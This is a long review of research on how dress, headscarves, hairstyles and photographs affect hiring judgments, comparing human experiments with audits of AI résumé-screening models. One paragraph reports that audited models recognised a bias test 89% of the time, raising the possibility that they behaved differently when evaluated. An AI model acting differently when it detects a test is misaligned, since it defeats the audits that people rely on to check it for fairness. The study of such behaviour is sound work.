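The students thought the sexualised outfit was less appropriate than the plain one in both jobs, but no less appropriate for the manager than for the receptionist. If people were only marking women down for breaking a dress code, the receptionist should have been marked down too. Glick offered another explanation in ABC News' *Can Sexy Women Climb the Corporate Ladder?* (2005). Men have traditionally held powerful jobs, so people associate those jobs with masculine personalities, and a sexualised woman fits that image badly.

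Finding an effect for the manager and none for the receptionist could reflect the same statistical mistake as in the newscaster study, but later experiments make that less likely. Wookey, Graves and Butler replicated the result with a larger sample and different materials in *Effects of a Sexy Appearance on Perceived Competence of Women* (2009). Participants rated a provocatively dressed chief executive as less competent than a professionally dressed one, and as less competent than an office assistant in either kind of dress.

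The pattern also appeared with much smaller differences in clothing. In *Unbuttoned*, Howlett, Pine and colleagues (2015) showed 54 female students and 90 employed women in England photographs of women in conservative office clothes. The pictures varied only in skirt length and the number of unfastened blouse buttons. The researchers blurred the faces so that attractiveness and facial expression could not affect the ratings, and participants saw each picture for at most five seconds. Participants rated a senior manager lower when her skirt was shorter and more of her blouse buttons were unfastened, but they did not rate a receptionist lower for the same changes.

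This experiment is the closest of these to a job application photograph, though an applicant's picture shows the face and rarely the skirt. It also suggests that an extra open button can matter, and that is far more common in application photographs than a red dress.

McDonagh and Saha did not vary the job, so their experiment cannot test the role of status. The other experiments found a human penalty for managers but not for receptionists, and a screening model can be compared against that pattern. The comparison could cover only women, because the experiments on job status did not include men.

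Sexualised dress may also affect how people judge the next applicant. PsyPost's *New research reveals how sexualization spillover can harm female job candidates* describes an experiment in which participants saw a woman presented in a sexualised way, then assessed a fictional candidate, Emily Miller, without seeing her picture. They rated the first woman as less competent and less warm, and this carried over to Miller, whom they also rated lower and were less likely to hire. A human reviewer who reads applications one after another could make the same error. A model might too if it compares several applicants in a single prompt, but not if it scores each application in a separate request.

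### The argument about dress codes

McDonagh and Saha also argue that sexualised dress codes reduce the perceived competence of women but not of men, and that this is an adverse effect of the kind prohibited by Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employment discrimination because of sex. Much of the case law is against them, as courts have generally allowed employers to set different dress rules for men and women. In the Ninth Circuit's *Jespersen v. Harrah's Operating Co* (2006), a bartender had lost her job after twenty years because she refused to wear the make-up that her casino required of women. Seven of the eleven judges ruled for the casino, holding that different rules for each sex are not enough and that she had shown neither a heavier burden on women nor a motive of stereotyping. In the Eighth Circuit's *Craft v. Metromedia Inc* (1985), a television news anchor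 lost a similar claim, although her station's guidelines had warned women *against* overly "sexy" clothing. However, the Ninth Circuit distinguished the casino's largely unisex uniform from sexually provocative ones and said that future plaintiffs might succeed with better evidence. An experiment on perceived competence could be part of that evidence, but McDonagh and Saha's argument requires a penalty that falls more heavily on women, which their experiment does not establish.

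## Job applications with photographs: experiments on race, headscarves and hair

For *Discrimination against Female Migrants Wearing Headscarves*, Weichselbaumer (2016) sent 1,474 fictitious applications to German firms. These firms were filling real vacancies, whereas participants in the studies of clothes and newscasters only gave ratings. Employers responded to 13.5% of applications from a woman with a Turkish name when she was bareheaded in her photograph, but to 4.2% when the same woman wore a headscarf.

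### How the correspondence method works

In a correspondence experiment, a researcher sends applications from fictitious people to advertised jobs and counts the callbacks. The applications match in everything that should matter, such as schooling and experience, and differ in the feature under test. If the researcher assigns the versions to employers at random, a difference in callbacks too large to be chance must come from that feature. The employers do not know about the experiment, so they have no reason to appear fairer than they are.

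Most of these experiments signal an applicant's origin with a name, but because German employers expect a photograph, Weichselbaumer could also test a headscarf without arousing suspicion. She hired a model who could pass as either German or Turkish and used pictures of her in the same pose for three applicants. These were Sandra Bauer, Meryem Öztürk without a headscarf, and Meryem Öztürk with one. Representatives of Berlin's Turkish community helped choose the pictures. The headscarf was tied in a modern way that left the throat uncovered, to suggest a woman who would fit easily into a secular office.

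The rest of each application was the same except for the contact details. Each woman was 27, had finished school and an office apprenticeship in Germany, and had four years' experience, so employers had no reason to doubt her German. Each also said she was single, because employers might otherwise have assumed a Turkish woman of that age was married.

For about a year, Weichselbaumer searched job portals every week for vacancies for secretaries, accountants and chief accountants in seven cities. She sent each employer only one application, whereas many correspondence experiments send several matched ones. She did this because German newspapers had written about such tests, and a personnel manager who received two nearly identical sets of certificates might have recognized the experiment. She counted invitations and expressions of interest as callbacks, and cancelled any interview within a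 day.

### What the name and the headscarf cost

| Applicant | All jobs | Chief accountant | Accountant | Secretary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German name, bareheaded | 18.8% of 474 | 27.3% of 77 | 29% of 107 | 12.8% of 290 |
| Turkish name, bareheaded | 13.5% of 498 | 19% of 84 | 19% of 121 | 9.6% of 293 |
| Turkish name, headscarf | 4.2% of 502 | 3.6% of 83 | 5.8% of 121 | 3.7% of 298 |

The Turkish name lowered the callback rate by 5.3 percentage points, and the headscarf lowered it by another 9.3. The rates and sample sizes imply 95% confidence intervals of 0.7 to 9.9 points for the name and 5.8 to 12.8 points for the headscarf. The bareheaded Turkish applicant's callback rate was 72% of the German applicant's, and the headscarf wearer's was 22%, both below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule.

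Only the headscarf penalty comes from the photograph. The same woman appeared in every photograph, so employers learned about Turkish origin from the name. An AI model that read only the text of these applications could reproduce the penalty for the name but not the one for the headscarf.

Weichselbaumer did not send applications showing Sandra Bauer, the applicant with a German name, in a headscarf, because few women in Germany with such names wear one. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a headscarf hurts the chances of a woman with a German name as much as those of a woman with a Turkish name.

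The headscarf seems to have mattered more in the higher-status job. To get one callback, the woman in the headscarf had to send 7.6 times as many applications as Sandra Bauer for chief accountant jobs, but only 3.5 times as many for secretarial jobs. The first ratio rests on just three callbacks, and the difference between the ratios could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ .25). The evidence is stronger in percentage points: the gap in callback rates between the two women was about 14 points wider for chief accountants than for secretaries, after adjusting for city, sector and time of year. But callback rates were lower for secretaries, which left less room for a gap. Anyone comparing an AI model with this pattern should decide beforehand whether to use ratios or percentage points.

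A later field experiment, *Discrimination unveiled*, covered Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. It separated the effect of wearing a headscarf from that of being Muslim by including applicants who signalled their religion only through volunteer work at a Muslim community centre. According to TRT World, in Germany and in Dutch jobs with a lot of customer contact, applicants wearing a headscarf in their photograph received about half as many positive responses as unveiled Muslim women. In Spain the difference was not statistically significant, so there is no single human headscarf penalty to compare a model against.

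Laboratory studies disagree on whether headscarves hurt applicants. Weichselbaumer describes an American experiment by Ghumman and Jackson in which students rated applicants' employability from their résumés and pictures. Men in turbans received the lowest ratings and women in headscarves the highest. In a German experiment by Unkelbach and colleagues, students had to quickly reject half of more than a hundred applicants, and they were more likely to reject women in headscarves. Where ratings and callbacks disagree, callbacks are the better guide to what employers do, because students never have to work with the people they choose and some may want to appear tolerant.

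### Black women's hair in consulting and advertising

In 2020, the management researchers Christy Zhou Koval and Ashleigh Shelby Rosette tested how hairstyles affect judgments of job applicants. Reynolds (2020), in *Black women with natural hair face biases from potential employers*, describes the first of their studies, in which 480 people imagined they were recruiters looking at applicants' Facebook profiles. Koval told MSUToday, Michigan State University's news service, that many recruiters admit to looking applicants up online. The applicants in the study were Black women with natural hair, such as afros, braids or twists, Black women with straightened hair, and white women with curly or straight hair. Participants rated each woman's professionalism and competence, and how likely they would be to choose her for an interview.

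Black women with natural hair scored lowest on all three measures. White women with curly hair also received lower professionalism ratings than white women with straight hair, so part of the penalty may apply to any hair that is not straight. But an afro and a white woman's curls are different changes in appearance, so the comparison does not show how much of the penalty depends on race.

The groups contained different women, some of whom may have looked more capable for other reasons. Koval and Rosette dealt with this by showing the same women with different hairstyles. *Research Suggests Bias Against Natural Hair Limits Job Opportunities for Black Women*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes one experiment in which two groups assessed the same Black candidate. The group that saw her with straight hair found her more professional, meaning more polished, refined and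 respectable, and recommended her more strongly for an interview.

The researchers then varied the industry. CNN (2020) reports that the participants in this comparison were MBA students, who are closer to real recruiters than the general public is. Natural hair lowered a Black woman's ratings for a consulting job but made no difference to her professionalism ratings or interview recommendations for an advertising job. A difference like this can arise by chance, as the newscaster experiment showed, but Reynolds reports that a further study found the same pattern. Koval and Rosette suggest that advertising has looser dress norms.

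Duke's and Reynolds's accounts give the direction of these penalties and a difference between industries, but not the size of any penalty. Researchers could use them to test whether an AI model shows the same pattern, but not whether its penalties are as large.

### Looking the part on Freelancer.com

The Freelancer.com study by Isamar Troncoso and Luo covers actual hires, unlike the hair experiments. Their data include 2,042,198 applications from 160,014 freelancers for jobs posted in the first half of 2018, an average of about 32 applications per job.

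To measure how much freelancers looked the part for a particular kind of work, Troncoso and Luo took 3,000 profile pictures at random and recruited people with experience in software or graphic design. Three to five of them rated each picture from 1 to 5 for how well the person seemed to fit a job in the rater's field. Troncoso and Luo averaged the ratings, divided the pictures into high and low fit, and trained a neural network on 80% of them. When tested on the rest, the network scored a high-fit picture above a low-fit one about 89% of the time for programmers and 86% for designers. They then used it to score all the freelancers' pictures. The scores therefore predict what a few raters would think of a picture, which may differ from what the client thought.

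Ratings of how much people looked like programmers correlated only weakly (0.22) with ratings of how much they looked like designers. Race, gender, a smile, glasses and a computer in view were among the best predictors of looking like a programmer. Picture quality was the best predictor of looking like a designer. Raters thought women looked less like programmers than men, but more like designers.

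Troncoso and Luo estimated the effect on hiring with a conditional logit model. This gives each applicant *j* a utility *u*, built from price, reviews, appearance and other features, and assumes that the client hires that applicant with probability

P(*j*) = exp(*u<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*u<sub>k</sub>*),

where the sum runs over everyone who applied for the job. The coefficient for looking the part was 0.089, on a score from 0 to 1. A typical difference in the score, one standard deviation, is 0.351, and it raises a freelancer's odds of being hired by a factor of exp(0.089 × 0.351) ≈ 1.03, or about 3%. That is roughly as much as a 5% change in price. The effect was stronger when the applicants for a job had similar numbers of reviews.

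Adjusting for gender, race, age and beauty reduced the coefficient only slightly, to 0.075, so those characteristics do not account for most of the advantage of looking the part, at least as a computer program judged them from the pictures. Troncoso and Luo also scored how competent and professional each person looked. Adding these scores did not change the main result, so the effect is not simply the competence penalty.

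### What the choice experiments added

Freelancers on the platform choose their own pictures, prices and jobs, so Troncoso and Luo also ran an experiment in which 399 college students chose a programmer to build them a personal website. Each student made 14 choices, each time from ten invented freelancers. Students had a reason to choose carefully because two of them, drawn at random, would get a real website from a programmer hired according to their preferences.

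The pictures covered every combination of high or low fit, two genders and four racial groups (Black, white, Indian and Far East Asian), with four pictures for each of the 16 combinations, so high-fit pictures were no more likely than low-fit ones to show a man or a white person. Students still preferred freelancers who looked suited to the job. They would pay about $14 more for one when the freelancers' reviews were similar, and $11 more when the reviews differed more.

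Other students made the same choices without seeing pictures. When reviews were similar, they chose a freelancer with both the higher rating and the larger number of reviews 72.1% of the time, compared with 65.5% for students who saw pictures. The photographs therefore drew some students away from the freelancers with the best records.

The effects of race and gender are harder to determine. When reviews were similar, race accounted for 7.7% of the weight in students' choices, looking the part for 5.3% and gender for 2.8%, compared with 37.2% for reputation. In studies of this kind, the weight usually reflects the gap between the option a person likes most and the one they like least. It is positive whichever group the person favours, and a gap is more likely to arise by chance with four racial groups than with two genders. Race may therefore have influenced choices about as much as looking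 the part did. The weights do not show which groups were disadvantaged, and the article's main text does not report this.

The students were also choosing between different people. Randomly combining pictures with prices and reviews removes the link between a freelancer's looks and record, but a high-fit picture may differ from a low-fit one in many ways. The experiment shows that looking suited to the job matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of any single feature, such as clothes.

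In a second experiment, with 425 students, Troncoso and Luo tested whether a "recommended" badge on the freelancers with the best reputations would reduce the influence of pictures. A single badge made no significant difference. With three badges, the weight students gave to whether a freelancer looked the part rose from 3.9% to 4.9%, perhaps because they used the pictures to choose among the recommended freelancers. The same could happen when a screening model shortlists similar applicants without considering their photographs, and a manager who can see the photographs makes the final choice.

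### Does a photograph carry real information about fit?

An employer might answer that a photograph helps predict who will do well. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* offers the strongest evidence for this view. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?*, the researchers used a neural network trained on photographs of people who had taken personality tests to infer personality traits from the LinkedIn pictures of more than 96,000 MBA graduates. These traits helped predict a graduate's school rank, pay and career advancement. They predicted about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did, and had little to do with test scores.

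Pay is a poor test of the employer's claim because people who can see the worker's face help set that worker's pay. If employers pay more to people whose looks they like, faces will predict pay even when looks are irrelevant to the work. Race also predicts pay, but that does not show that race makes anyone better at a job. Marius Guenzel, one of the researchers, urges caution about technology that relies on traits people cannot easily change.

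Troncoso and Luo looked at performance more directly. They found that looking the part had correlations of at most 0.03 in either direction with freelancers' ratings, qualifications and record of finishing on time and on budget. It also did not predict better results on the jobs in the study. This is evidence against the employer's argument, but weaker than it seems, because the median freelancer had a perfect five-star average, and ratings that hardly vary cannot show much about who does better work.

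The woman in Weichselbaumer's photographs had the same face and the same record with and without the headscarf, so employers were not responding to any difference in her ability. But they could still have used the headscarf to guess at something the application did not cover, such as her personality. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by one's beliefs about the average member of their group.

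Weichselbaumer tested this explanation by attaching a reference letter to about a third of the applications. The letter described the applicant as friendly, diligent and quick to learn. It should have helped Meryem Öztürk if employers had only lacked information about her personality, but it left the callback rate for the woman in the headscarf almost unchanged and lowered Sandra Bauer's by about 7 points. Weichselbaumer thinks employers had assumed the German applicant was excellent, and the letter described her as merely good. The gap between the two women shrank from about 18 points to 10, but this change was only marginally significant. Beliefs about personality may explain part of the gap, but a large part remained when employers received the same praise of both women.

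Another version of the objection is that employers disliked the headscarf only because it appeared in an application photograph, where they expect conventional dress. Weichselbaumer replies that the woman loses the job either way. She adds that some women include such a picture to avoid wasting time on employers who would never hire them. Firms whose advertisements asked for a neat appearance did not penalise the headscarf more than others did, but this is weak evidence because only about 3% of the advertisements mentioned appearance.

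Natural hair is an even less plausible sign of ability. If it indicated a woman's general competence, recruiters should have cared about it in advertising as well as in consulting. According to Duke, Rosette also points out that some straightening treatments cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and can damage the hair and scalp. Straight hair may therefore reflect whether an applicant can afford the treatment and is willing to risk the damage.

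Experiments that vary one feature of the same person show that employers treat equally qualified people differently because of that feature. This unequal treatment matters to rejected applicants, even though the experiments cannot rule out that the feature is related to performance among real applicants.

### Dress, race and gender in one experiment

No human hiring experiment seems to have varied dress, race and gender together, although an obscure one may exist. *The Effects of Rater Sex, Ratee Sex and Applicant Attire* (Taylor, 1985) varied dress and gender but not race. Raters saw two men and two women in formal, intermediate and casual clothes as candidates to manage a department store. The effect of the clothes depended on the sex of both the rater and the candidate.

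| Study | Dress or grooming | Race or origin | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Richer-looking or poorer-looking clothes | Black and white | Men only |
| McDonagh and Saha | Professional or sexualised dress | Not varied | One woman and one man |
| Taylor | Formal, intermediate or casual clothes | Not varied | Women and men |
| Weichselbaumer | Headscarf, with the Turkish name only | German or Turkish name | Women only |
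| Koval and Rosette | Hairstyle | Black and white | Women only |
| Troncoso and Luo | Not varied separately | Four groups | Women and men |

Adding up the separate results for race and gender would not show how clothes affect callbacks for Black women. Suppose casual clothes lower the callback rate by 4 percentage points for white men, by 5 for white women and by 6 for Black men. The penalty is then 1 point larger for women and 2 points larger for Black applicants, which adds up to 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 points for Black women. The true figure could be 3 or 12, because employers may have expectations about Black women's dress that do not follow from their expectations about women and about Black people. Only an experiment that includes Black women in both kinds of clothes can measure the penalty.

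The studies are also too different to combine, because they come from different countries, measure different outcomes, and vary even in the basic effects of race and gender. *Gender and race effects on job candidate evaluation over time* (Watkins, 2022) tested gender in one experiment and race in another, with 661 participants in total, and found little evidence of bias in hiring decisions. Participants formed an impression from a résumé before learning the candidate's gender or race at the interview stage. But Watkins cites a review of 24 field experiments in which white applicants received 36% more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants.

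The sample size required may explain why nobody has done the full experiment with real employers. It would test whether the extra dress penalty for women differs between Black and white applicants, which takes eight versions of each application, two kinds of dress for each of four groups. The estimate of that difference has a standard error four times that of a simple average effect, so equal precision requires 16 times as many applications. With a callback rate of 12%, the average in Weichselbaumer's experiment, a researcher would need about 21,000 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. Weichselbaumer sent 1,474 in about a year.

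## Résumés scored by AI with and without a photograph

AI models that score résumés with names but no photographs do not reliably repeat the human preference for white or male applicants. Some older models did, but most newer ones show no gap or a small gap in the opposite direction. In Yu and colleagues' PopResume dataset, adding headshots to the same résumés usually shifted scores in favour of men and of applicants who were not white, mostly by less than half a point out of 100.

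### Scores based on a name

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) is the best-known study to find that AI models show the same racial and gender preferences as people. It tested three embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. Wilson and Caliskan put different names at the top of 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions, and selected the 10% most similar to each job. White-associated names did better in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test.

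But the white names were about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the Black men's names, roughly matching the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, the result reversed, and Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may have been responding to how common a name was rather than to the race it suggested. Black applicants with rare names would be at a disadvantage in either case, but the experiment is weak evidence that these models favor white people because of their race.

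The 85.1% also doesn't measure how large the preference was. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the data for the top 50 places when white men competed with Black men. In one of the three models, GritLM, the less successful group's selection rate averaged 76% of the other's, and it fell below the four-fifths threshold in 55% of screenings. Some of this gap would appear even if names made no difference, because the ratio always divides the lower rate by the higher one. If a coin toss had decided each of the 50 places, the ratio would still have averaged about 81%, and 48% of screenings would have fallen below the threshold.

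*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapts a correspondence experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Those companies called back applicants with white names 1.6 percentage points more often than applicants with Black names. Gao and colleagues wrote 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name. Using about 6,000 real job postings, they asked 14 language models to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

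Only the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, repeated the human penalty for Black names. Of 24,024 pairs, it accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the only model that favoured men. Of the 12 later models tested for gender, ten favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and two showed no clear gap.

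Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 Turbo's racial gap was larger than the employers' 1.6 points. But the model accepted 91% of applicants, so Black applicants' acceptance rate was about 98% of white applicants'. In an earlier US experiment they cite, about 6.5% of applications led to a callback, so a gap of 3.2 points meant that white names received 50% more callbacks than Black ones. In relative terms, the model favored white applicants far less than the employers did.

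Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training moved models first away from the human pattern and then towards neutrality. That is plausible, but their evidence for a change over time depends on a single 2023 model, and they did not test the effect of that training.

The direction of a model's bias can also change between experiments. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. In this experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women by about 0.45 points. The résumés and the question both differed between the experiments, so either could explain the change.

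In the experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.379 points higher than white men, white women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower. Averaged over women and men, Black applicants scored only about 0.07 points below white applicants, so comparing applicants by race alone would not reveal the penalty for Black men. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, that penalty lowered Black men's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points.

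### Scoring one applicant or choosing between two

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The models had to choose one candidate, then choose again with the names swapped. They chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women overall. Adding a line that stated each applicant's gender raised that share to 58.9%. When the models scored the same CVs one at a time, the women's advantage was small, at 0.09 standard deviations, and no individual model showed a significant difference.

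The models chose the first CV 63.5% of the time, so being listed first raised an applicant's chance of selection about twice as much as having a woman's name. Rozado presented each pair with the names in both orders, so this preference doesn't distort the gender result. An employer who submits each pair only once doesn't cancel out the effect of order.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé and rated her as more qualified, but recommended paying her less.

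The newest models in these name audits show the least bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

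One possible explanation is that the models recognised the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them several copies of one profile under different names, the models ranked all the copies equally. Asked what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But the models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not show a hidden racial preference. In a disguised version, where the candidates also differed in quality, the models described the request as a fairness or bias test only 2% of the time, and there was still no clear racial gap. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their results may not apply to photographs.

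### How PopResume was built

Most name audits attach different names to the same résumé, which removes the differences in education and experience between real groups of applicants. Yu and colleagues kept those differences in PopResume.

The researchers began with US census survey data on employed people aged 18 to 44 in five occupations: nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. This gave them a realistic mix of gender, race, age, state and education. They estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey and drew names from social security and census records. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with fictional schools and employers. This produced 60,884 résumés, ranging from 5,910 for construction labourers to 17,632 for nurses.

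Four vision-language models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) scored images of the résumés from 0 to 100, with and without a headshot. An image generator made the headshots to match each applicant's age, race and gender. Four language models also scored the résumés as plain text.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let *Y* be an applicant's score and *W* the contents of the résumé. *W*<sub>F</sub> stands for the contents the applicant would have as a woman and *W*<sub>M</sub> for the contents the same applicant would have as a man. The total effect of being a man rather than a woman is

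TE = E[*Y*(man, *W*<sub>M</sub>)] − E[*Y*(woman, *W*<sub>F</sub>)].

The direct effect changes the applicant's gender but keeps the contents of the woman's résumé:

NDE = E[*Y*(man, *W*<sub>F</sub>)] − E[*Y*(woman, *W*<sub>F</sub>)].

The indirect effect keeps the applicant a man and changes the contents:

NIE = E[*Y*(man, *W*<sub>M</sub>)] − E[*Y*(man, *W*<sub>F</sub>)].

The N in both abbreviations stands for "natural", and the two effects add up to the total.

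Suppose a model adds two points to a résumé's score when the photograph shows a man. The women in an applicant pool average 70 points. The men have less experience, which lowers their average score by two points, so they also average 70. The direct effect of being a man is +2, the indirect effect through experience is −2, and the total effect is zero. An auditor who compared only the averages would miss that any woman would score two points lower than a man with an identical résumé.

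Yu and colleagues then split the indirect effect into two parts. The first comes from qualifications (education and years of experience), and an employer may be able to defend it in a US court as a business necessity. The second comes from proxies (the applicant's name and address), which can reveal race or gender but are weak evidence of ability. Yu and colleagues call this second part redlining, after the practice of refusing services to people in certain neighbourhoods.

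The size of each part can depend on which one changes first, so Yu and colleagues average over both orders. Let *S*(*q*, *p*) be men's average score with qualifications *q* and proxies *p*, each set to the value for men (M) or women (F). The effect through qualifications is

BIE = ½{[*S*(M, M) − *S*(F, M)] + [*S*(M, F) − *S*(F, F)]},

and the effect through proxies is

RIE = ½{[*S*(M, M) − *S*(M, F)] + [*S*(F, M) − *S*(F, F)]}.

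In the example above, *S*(F, F) is 72 and *S*(M, M) is 70. Suppose *S*(M, F) is 69 and *S*(F, M) is 72. Switching to men's qualifications then lowers *S* by 2 points if the proxies have already changed and by 3 points if they have not. The effect through qualifications is the average of these two changes, −2.5. The effect through proxies, calculated the same way, is +0.5, and the two effects add up to the indirect effect of −2.

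This split depends on a judgement about which differences are fair, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. If women have less experience because employers discriminated against them earlier, the formula still attributes the resulting gap to qualifications. PopResume also gives only a US state as the address. A state conveys much less about race than a neighbourhood would, so the dataset is a weak test of redlining in the usual sense.

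Nobody can observe the same applicant as both a man and a woman, so Yu and colleagues estimated these averages with two sets of models. One set predicted scores from the applicant's group and résumé, and the other predicted the group from the résumé. They combined the two so that good predictions from one could compensate for errors in the other.

### What changed when the résumés had photographs

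Yu and colleagues report that photographs noticeably increased the size of the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. They do not define "noticeably", but the number matches their detailed results for gender, where the direct effect was significant only with photographs in eight comparisons.

The table gives the direct effect of gender in points, without and then with photographs. Positive numbers favour men, and an asterisk marks an effect whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

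| Occupation | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 0.64* → 0.16 | −0.03 → 0.14* | −1.15* → 0.39* | 0.11 → 1.91* |
| Construction labourers | −0.32* → −0.86* | 0.14* → 7.36* | 0.02 → 1.16* | 2.96* → 0.44* |
| Schoolteachers | 0.74* → 0.19 | −0.05 → 0.10* | −0.36* → −0.91* | 2.45* → −0.13 |
| Nurses | −0.37* → −0.14 | 0.28* → 0.20* | 0.04 → −0.58* | −0.81 → 0.94* |
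| Software developers | −0.15 → −0.32* | −0.22* → 0.40* | −0.63* → −0.53* | −0.38 → 0.69* |

In the other 12 comparisons, the direct effect was already significant without photographs. When photographs were added, it grew in four, shrank in four, and was no longer significant in four. Across all comparisons, the number of significant effects favouring men rose from six without photographs to 11 with them, while the number favouring women fell from six to five.

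A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that three of the eight increases could be due to chance: Gemini's for nurses and software developers, and Qwen's for software developers. As the newscaster experiment showed, a result can become statistically significant without changing by a statistically significant amount. Gemini's direct effect for nurses, for example, went from −0.81 to 0.94, but the first figure has a confidence interval from −3.7 to 2.1.

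For race, Yu and colleagues compared white applicants with everyone else. Again, eight of the 20 direct effects became significant once the résumés had photographs. This time the direction also changed clearly. Seven of the nine significant effects favoured white applicants when there were no photographs, but 13 of 15 favoured non-white applicants when there were. For example, GPT-4o's direct effect for software developers went from 0.04 points in favour of white applicants to 0.92 points against them.

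### A direct effect where there should be none

Yu and colleagues found a significant direct effect of gender or race in 49 of 80 cases without photographs, which reveals a problem with the method. PopResume's rules build a résumé from the applicant's age, name, state, education and experience. Once those are fixed, nothing else in a résumé without a photograph depends on gender or race, so the direct effect should be zero.

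Yu and colleagues conclude that models infer gender or race from details such as names and education. Models may well do this, but the direct effect is supposed to hold the name fixed, so an effect that depends on the name should count as indirect. A more likely reason for the estimated direct effect is that the analysis sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, using a 75% cutoff, instead of using the exact names. A name that is 80% male therefore counted the same as one that is 100% male. The estimates also depend heavily on a small number of unusual applicants, because few men have female-typical names.

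The results without photographs show how large the method's errors can be. For gender, the VLMs' significant direct effects without photographs ranged from −1.15 to 2.96 points. Most of the effects with photographs fall within that range, so they are weak evidence that the photographs changed the scores. The racial result is more convincing, because the range without photographs was only −0.24 to 0.17 and ten of the 15 significant effects with photographs were larger than either figure.

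The same problem weakens Yu and colleagues' examples of direct and indirect effects cancelling out, none of which involved photographs. They found six such examples in 120 cases, including one in which Mistral-7B's scores for construction labourers showed a direct effect of −2.43 and an indirect effect of +2.67. Cancellation could still hide discrimination in a real system.

### A simpler measure of what the photographs did

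The total effect is clearer evidence because it does not depend on how the analysis groups names. The models scored the same résumés with and without headshots, so any change in the total gap beyond chance must come from the headshots.

By this measure, photographs shifted the gender gap towards men in 15 of 20 comparisons. The median shift was about 0.23 points in men's favour. GPT-4o's shifts matched occupational stereotypes most closely, with photographs helping men in construction and software and women in teaching and nursing.

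The largest effect by far was in InternVL2-8B's scores for construction jobs. The model scored men 0.07 points higher than women when résumés had no photographs and 7.16 points higher when they did. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a cutoff that admitted half of the men would admit about 24% of the women, far below the four-fifths threshold. If the gap were only the median shift, the same cutoff would admit about 49% of the women. An employer could therefore see almost no effect from photographs in most jobs but a severe one in a particular job.

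Adding photographs shifted the racial gap in favour of applicants who were not white in 17 of 20 comparisons, with a median shift of about 0.28 points. For GPT-4o, this happened in all five occupations, by 0.4 to 0.6 points. This is the opposite of the preference for white applicants in the US field experiments. It also differs from the results of name audits, in which many newer models already favoured Black names without a photograph.

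PopResume's racial comparison put Black applicants, Asian applicants and others who were not white in one group, so its published averages cannot rule out a penalty for Black applicants. A model could penalise Black applicants and favour Asian ones, and the average would show only an advantage for the combined group. The averages could also hide a penalty for Black men but not Black women, which GPT-3.5 Turbo showed when it scored résumés with names alone.

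The choice of models is another reason for caution. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are no longer their developers' newest models, and the other two are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Newer models gave different results in the name audits and may also respond differently to photographs.

### What the headshots could not test

Yu and colleagues asked the image generator for a professional headshot in formal attire for every applicant. They did not include casual or sexualised clothes, or compare richer-looking clothes with poorer-looking ones. They therefore did not test whether a VLM repeats the human penalties for dress.

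The clothes could still have affected the results for gender and race. "Formal attire" can describe different outfits, and an image generator might give most men a suit and tie but many women a blouse. The direct effect of gender would then include the model's response to ties. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that hairstyles, glasses and other details varied in ways they did not control. Using thousands of pictures would largely average out variation unrelated to gender or race, but not variation that differs between groups.

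Hair is a particular concern because natural hair lowered Black women's ratings in the experiments by Koval and Rosette. If the generator gave most Black women straight hair, PopResume would miss a penalty that many real applicants face. If it gave most of them natural hair, any penalty for the hairstyle would appear as an effect of race.

Yu and colleagues used CLIP to classify each headshot by gender and race, and the results matched the instructions for every picture. A separate program's age estimates were off by an average of 6.6 years. Both checks used software rather than human raters, and neither covered clothes, hair or picture quality.

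## The same candidate in different clothes: how AI choices change

Vision-language models and people both tend to prefer job candidates who wear business clothes in professional surroundings. But the experiments that found this changed the clothes and surroundings together, so the effect of clothes alone is still unknown.

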